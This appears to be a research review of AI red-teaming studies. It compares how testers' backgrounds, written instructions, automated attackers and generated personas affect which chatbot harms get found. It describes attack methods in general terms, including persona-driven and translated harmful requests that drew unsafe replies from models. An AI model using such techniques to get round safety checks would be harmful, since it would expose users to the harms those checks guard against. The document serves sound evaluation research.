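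In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists gave consistent reasons for their scores, but their priorities differed. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. Averaging their scores would produce a rating that none of them agreed with.

More specific questions may reduce such disagreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians judged whether chatbots met explicit criteria in conversations about adolescents' mental health, and three of them rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.55. The two studies used different tasks and measures of agreement, so the criteria may not be the only reason for the higher figure.

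Profession could affect ratings even if psychiatrists disagree with one another. Women in DIVE disagreed with one another a great deal, yet their average rating still differed from men's. Engineers could likewise vary widely and still be more lenient than caseworkers on average. Jafari and colleagues had only three psychiatrists and no comparison group, so they couldn't test for such a difference.

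### Judging a harm and finding it

Even a perfect comparison of engineers with other raters would measure only how people judge a known problem, while red teamers also have to anticipate new ones. One DIVE prompt was "a group of smart mathematics students". The prompt looks harmless, so someone had to suspect that it might produce a biased image before anyone could rate that image.

For 366 of DIVE's 1,000 pairs, the person who submitted the image called it unsafe but all five policy raters called it safe. Some submitters may have noticed a harm that the policy raters couldn't recognize even when shown the image. Others may have exaggerated, since people who enter a competition to find harmful images have a reason to call their images harmful. Rastogi and colleagues don't report separately how DIVE's raters judged these 366 pairs, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

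Recognising that the benefits chatbot has given the wrong appeal deadline depends more on knowledge than on values. A rater who cares about poor claimants will still approve the answer if she doesn't know the rule, and a caseworker who knows the rule can't catch the error unless someone asks the chatbot about deadlines.

Suppose one team in 20 thinks to ask about deadlines in Spanish, and its rater recognises a wrong answer half the time. Then 2.5% of teams would find the mistake. If raters recognised it 60% of the time, 3% of teams would find it. If twice as many teams asked the question, 5% would find it, even with the original raters. Experiments like DIVE measure only how well raters recognise problems, because the researchers supply every output.

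Raters can help find harms if they can write comments as well as give scores. DIVE's raters left 5,372 comments, and Wang and colleagues found objections in them that the categories of bias, violence and explicit content didn't cover. Some people found distorted faces disturbing, though the instructions didn't mention image quality. Others thought an image was harmless but the prompt behind it was racist. A red team could turn such comments into new tests, although a third of the raters left none.

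## Experiments that vary who builds or attacks a system, or what they are told

Researchers can learn who would find a harm only by having people build or attack a system and comparing the results. A few experiments have done this, and some also varied the data, rewards or instructions people received.

### Four hundred engineers, one assignment

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same task: to write a program that used biographical details from a job application to predict people's scores on a maths test. Each engineer ran the program on 20,000 people who were not in its training data. The researchers knew everyone's real score, so they could measure the errors in all 8.2 million predictions. They also compared predictions for applicants who were identical except for gender.

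Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Group | Data for building the program | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
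| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting for a biased sample |

In their preregistered plan, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased sample as one that fits social stereotypes about who is good at maths. They also planned to vary, within each group, the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn.

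Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to incentives, and this difference in behavior accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most of those given it didn't follow it, and they wrote worse programs than engineers who received only the reminder.

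The guidance, which researchers assigned at random, was in effect a very short course, so the mixed result is weak evidence about the effects of four years of education. The result also doesn't prove that understanding the guidance reduced bias, because the engineers who understood it may already have been more skilled.

In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, women, minority engineers and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased programs than the others. VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its headline and text. The researchers' four-page summary gives no effect sizes. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could have missed a real difference for that group.

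Although no group was less biased than another, people from the same group tended to make the same mistakes. Two men's errors were more likely to match than those of a man and a woman, so averaging predictions across genders gave better results. To see why, suppose each engineer's predictions have an average squared error of 100 and no tendency to be too high or too low. Averaging two engineers' predictions then gives an error of

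100 × (1 + correlation between their errors) / 2

The error falls only to 90 if the correlation is 0.8, but to 70 if it is 0.4. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If the biased data led both engineers to underestimate women by ten points, their average would also be ten points too low.

This is the best experimental evidence that a varied team can have an advantage even when none of its members is individually better. But everyone in the experiment was an engineer or training to be one, so it can't show whether a caseworker would make different mistakes. The participants also built programs to meet a set goal and did not decide which harms to look for.

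### Attackers from the group under attack

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), came closer to the question of who finds failures. In it, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation from up to five parts: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the red teamer chose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

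For attacks aimed at a demographic group, the researchers planned to draw half the red teamers from that group and half from outside it, because they expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better. Two raters judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and if they disagreed strongly, a third person weighed their reasons. Most of these raters belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers collected extra ratings from outsiders for comparison.

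The table separates attackers' results from raters' results. The attackers' figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which reports success in two ways.

| Result | Members of the targeted group | Others | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers: success rate, first measure | 41% | 35% | No |
| Attackers: success rate, second measure | 26% | 29% | No |
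| Raters: judged hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Raters: judged stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | No |

Belonging to the targeted group affected how people judged hate speech but had no clear effect on how often their attacks succeeded. A modest effect on attacks is still possible, because on the first measure of attack success, members could have done anywhere from about 1 percentage point worse to 13 points better.

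The difference between raters is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. For the two rules combined, the text gives the share of cases judged to break a rule as 45% for members and 30% for outsiders, but the paper's table gives 39% for outsiders, which is closer to the figures for each rule separately. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something the user had said.

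Whether an attack counts as a success depends on who judges it, so a change of judge can look like a change in the attackers' skill. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight judging methods to the same outputs. The choice of method and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model seemed safer. If each team in a study scores its own attacks, readers can't tell whether a team with a higher score found more failures or held the model to a stricter standard.

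Success rates also can't show whether two groups of testers found different things. Members of a stereotyped group might have drawn out stereotypes that outsiders had never heard of, while outsiders drew out well-known ones equally often. The rates would be the same, but a company that hired only outsiders would miss the stereotypes that only members knew.

### What red teamers ask and what users complain about

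Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with the topics of conversations from three other sources: Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers, the 2023 DEF CON event, and real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to group similar ones into 20 clusters, which reviewers named. The table shows each source's share of conversations in six of those clusters.

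| Subject | Real users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Images and software | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11% | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 1% | 1% |

STAR's instructions worked as intended, since its conversations concentrated on gender and race. With looser instructions, people in the other two exercises settled on different subjects, such as malicious requests at Anthropic and passwords at DEF CON, and coverage was no broader.

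Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that real users flagged but about 1% or less of those in every red-teaming exercise. A wrong appeal deadline from the benefits chatbot would probably fall into this category. Crowdworkers, conference visitors and a group that DeepMind recruited for its demographic variety all neglected it, and all had the same task of making a chatbot misbehave. This suggests that a company could put very different people on a red team and still miss wrong advice unless it also changed the threat model.

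The exercises differed in date, model and purpose as well as in who took part, so the comparison is not an experiment. Weidinger and colleagues warn that differences in style may have affected the clusters. Users probably also flag a lot of bad advice because they ask for a lot of advice.

### Few comparisons between professions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the make-up of a red team can influence which risks it covers. But recent studies with unusual red teams tend to lack a comparison group, so they can't show how large that influence is. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities tested chatbots for the stereotype that people from these universities are less able. They used their experience of discrimination to find biased answers. The study had no group of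 graduates from prestigious universities doing the same task, so we can't tell which failures only the regional group would have found.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop that brought together clinicians and computer scientists. Unusually, the user in its threat model is a health worker trying to help a patient, not an attacker. A similar exercise for the benefits chatbot would treat the user as an honest claimant and might well uncover the wrong deadline. Every team in the workshop included both clinical and technical members, which was a sensible way to find failures but means the results can't be divided by profession. An experiment on professional background would also need some teams made up only of clinicians and others only of computer scientists.

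### Changing only the instructions

If people with very different backgrounds can neglect the same harms, their instructions may matter more than their backgrounds. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 past exercises and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways. They tested some of these differences by simulation.

The researchers started with five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each set in nine ways, asking for one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five models. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged every reply.

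| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Detail about the harm** | |
| Broad | 18.3% |
| Intermediate | 16.1% |
| Specific | 17.3% |
| **Length** | |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| **Examples** | |
| Included | 21.7% |
| Left out | 14.4% |
| **Definition of harm** | |
| Included | 15.1% |
| Left out | 18.7% |

No single level of detail in the instructions worked best for every harm. For harm to autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with broad instructions to 15.3% with specific ones, but for psychological harm it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%.

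The effects of examples and definitions are much less certain than they might seem from the number of attempts. The researchers varied the harm and the level of detail themselves, but each of the five original texts either had examples or didn't. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing five texts that also differ in many other ways, and more attacks with the same texts wouldn't solve this.

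The choice of harm had a clearer effect. On average, changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model altered them by a factor of about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, increases of that size would raise it to about 20% and 21%. A company that reports a success rate without the instructions given to the attackers therefore leaves out something nearly as important as the name of the model.

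This matters for professional culture because whoever writes the instructions can influence every later test, even if machines do all the searching. An engineer who never thinks of appeal deadlines could write one page of instructions that leads to a million attacks on other subjects. Having a caseworker help write that page might change far more than hiring her to run the attacks.

Feffer and colleagues, however, tested AI agents, not people. They suggest that a formal definition of harm may lower the success rate because it triggers safety refusals, which wouldn't stop a human red teamer. People can also ask what an instruction means, or ignore it. Every version named the harm to look for, so the simulation measured how well the attacker pursued that harm, not whether it would have found others.

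### Do automated attackers make human testers unnecessary?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to break through language models' defences in 30 set challenges. People solved 69.5% of the challenges where they automated at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6% of those where they worked only by hand.

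The challenges ran on a platform built by the researchers' own company, Dreadnode, and users chose whether to automate their attacks. Those who could write the necessary software may have been better attackers anyway. The researchers also identified automation partly by the number of requests, so some of its apparent benefit may come from persistence. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

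Automated attackers have since become stronger. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's automated attacker found more successful attacks than human red teamers on scenarios from a 2025 competition.

Gaikwad accepts that automation wins such contests but denies that this shows human testers are dispensable. In each contest, someone has already listed what counts as a failure. An automated attacker can search that list more thoroughly than any person, but searching doesn't add missing harms to it. Gaikwad therefore wants evaluators to measure how efficiently a tester searches a given list separately from how quickly new kinds of harm get added to it.

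Besides Anderson's cash machines, Gaikwad cites pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones, a disparity that more tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed.

The example supports Gaikwad's point about narrow tests better than the further claim that only outsiders can fix them. The original researchers could have found the problem by testing a wider range of patients. In another of Gaikwad's examples, the US Food and Drug Administration began excluding women who could become pregnant from most early drug trials in 1977, then reversed its own policy in 1993. A rule that requires broader testing can work even if the same people do the testing.

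### A test in six languages

To see whether standard tests miss harms in other languages, Gaikwad gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Software translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another small model labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left out 25 requests about copyright because they tested whether the model knew a language well enough to reproduce song lyrics in it.

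None of the 75 remaining requests produced an unsafe reply in English. In the other languages, 35 of 375 did, or 9.3%. The number of unsafe replies ranged from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali.

Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time, but this assumes that the 375 requests are independent, when they are 75 requests in five translations each. Comparing each language separately with English avoids this problem. Five unsafe replies against none would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and eight against none about 0.3% of the time, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

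The labels are a bigger weakness because no native speaker checked them, and the model that produced them may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. A poor translation could also change what a request means. Gaikwad calls the results a lower bound because prompts written for local users might cause more failures. But if the labelling model wrongly marked safe replies as unsafe, the true failure rate could be lower than reported.

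Even if every label is right, the test supports only part of Gaikwad's argument. All the harms came from HarmBench's existing list, so the test found known harms in new languages but no new kind of harm. Once someone had the idea of adding languages, software did nearly all the work, in about two hours on one computer. It is hard to say whether that idea required a different background or just attention to a known problem.

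The multilingual studies that Gaikwad cites are similarly mixed as evidence:

- MM-ART, an automated method, found up to 195% more safety failures in long conversations in other languages than in single exchanges in English. This comparison changes the length of the conversation as well as the language, so language may account for only part of the increase.
- UbuntuGuard uses questions by 155 experts from African countries. It showed that tests centred on English make models look safer in other languages than they are. This is the best support for involving local experts, because they wrote the questions themselves.
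- An experiment with 118 people in India and the United States found that AI writing assistants pushed their users towards Western styles and helped the Americans more. It shows that a product can serve some users worse, but it didn't test who would notice.

Gaikwad also cites STAR as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their backgrounds prepare them to expect. STAR supports this for people who judge replies to hateful prompts, but not for people who try to elicit those replies, because belonging to the targeted group made no clear difference to their success.

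Gaikwad names results that would prove the argument wrong, such as an automated attacker that starts from an English-centred list and finds harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators do. The attackers in Gaikwad's argument search a list that someone gives them, so a capable model might still do well if asked to suggest what the list leaves out. One red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* preferred to have experts from many fields supply the first examples and principles, and automated tools build on them.

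### Giving automated attackers a persona

Having the attacker imitate different people might also broaden automated tests. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added personas to RainbowPlus, an existing automated attacker. Some personas were experts, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote four personas themselves, had a language model generate others to suit each prompt, and tested all of them on six models.

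| Attacker | Average success rate | Variety of wording (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Two fixed experts | 21.0% and 25.7% | 0.55 and 0.58 |
| Two fixed ordinary users | 14.3% and 13.3% | 0.57 and 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The attacker succeeded more often with an expert persona than with no persona, while ordinary-user personas mostly made the wording more varied. The best average gain was 68%. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had reported a gain of "up to 144.1%" for an earlier version of the method, but that was its most favourable result.

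Neither measure shows whether personas find new kinds of harm. The variety score depends on how many words the prompts share, so an attacker could score well by asking for the same dangerous information in different words. Every attack also began with a harmful request from HarmBench, so a persona based on the Spanish-speaking claimant would rephrase a request about weapons in words she might use, but would never ask when her appeal is due.

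The method may be more useful for prompting people's own ideas. Deng, Jha and colleagues had 11 practitioners who evaluate or red-team AI write personas, and all were surprised by some of the attacks the software produced. One whose persona was a product designer received a prompt about neglecting disabled people's needs. The practitioners said they would not have thought of such ideas themselves, although they didn't compare the software's suggestions with those of a colleague from another profession. The researchers warn that personas can be stereotyped and fall far short of real people's expertise and experience.

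### How much a second team adds

To judge how much a new person, machine or persona adds to its testing, a company needs to know both how many failures the new tester finds and how many of those the company had already found.

Suppose the benefits chatbot has 100 failure modes, and a team of security specialists finds 40 of them. The company can afford one more team. A second security team would also find 40, but only 8 of them would be new. A team of caseworkers would find 30, of which 18 would be new.

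| Second team | Failures it finds | Already found | New | Total for both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 40 | 32 | 8 | 48 |
| Caseworkers | 30 | 12 | 18 | 58 |

The caseworkers find fewer failures but add more than twice as many new ones. The company should expect an overlap of 12 if the two teams' findings are unrelated, because the caseworkers find 30% of all failures and so would find about 30% of the first team's 40.

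Teams with different backgrounds may still find many of the same failures. If both teams worked from the same list of harms, the first team might also find 25 of the 30 failures that the caseworkers find. The caseworkers would then add only five, and the second security team would be the better choice. In this example, the caseworkers add more than the second security team only if the overlap is below 22.

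Cowgill and colleagues found that men tend to repeat one another's errors, which gives some reason to expect a larger overlap between similar teams. But those were prediction errors, not failures found by a red team, and none of these experiments measured the overlap between professions. Counting failures also treats them all as equally serious. If one of the eight new security failures exposed every claimant's records, the company might reasonably prefer finding that one to finding all 18 that the caseworkers would add.
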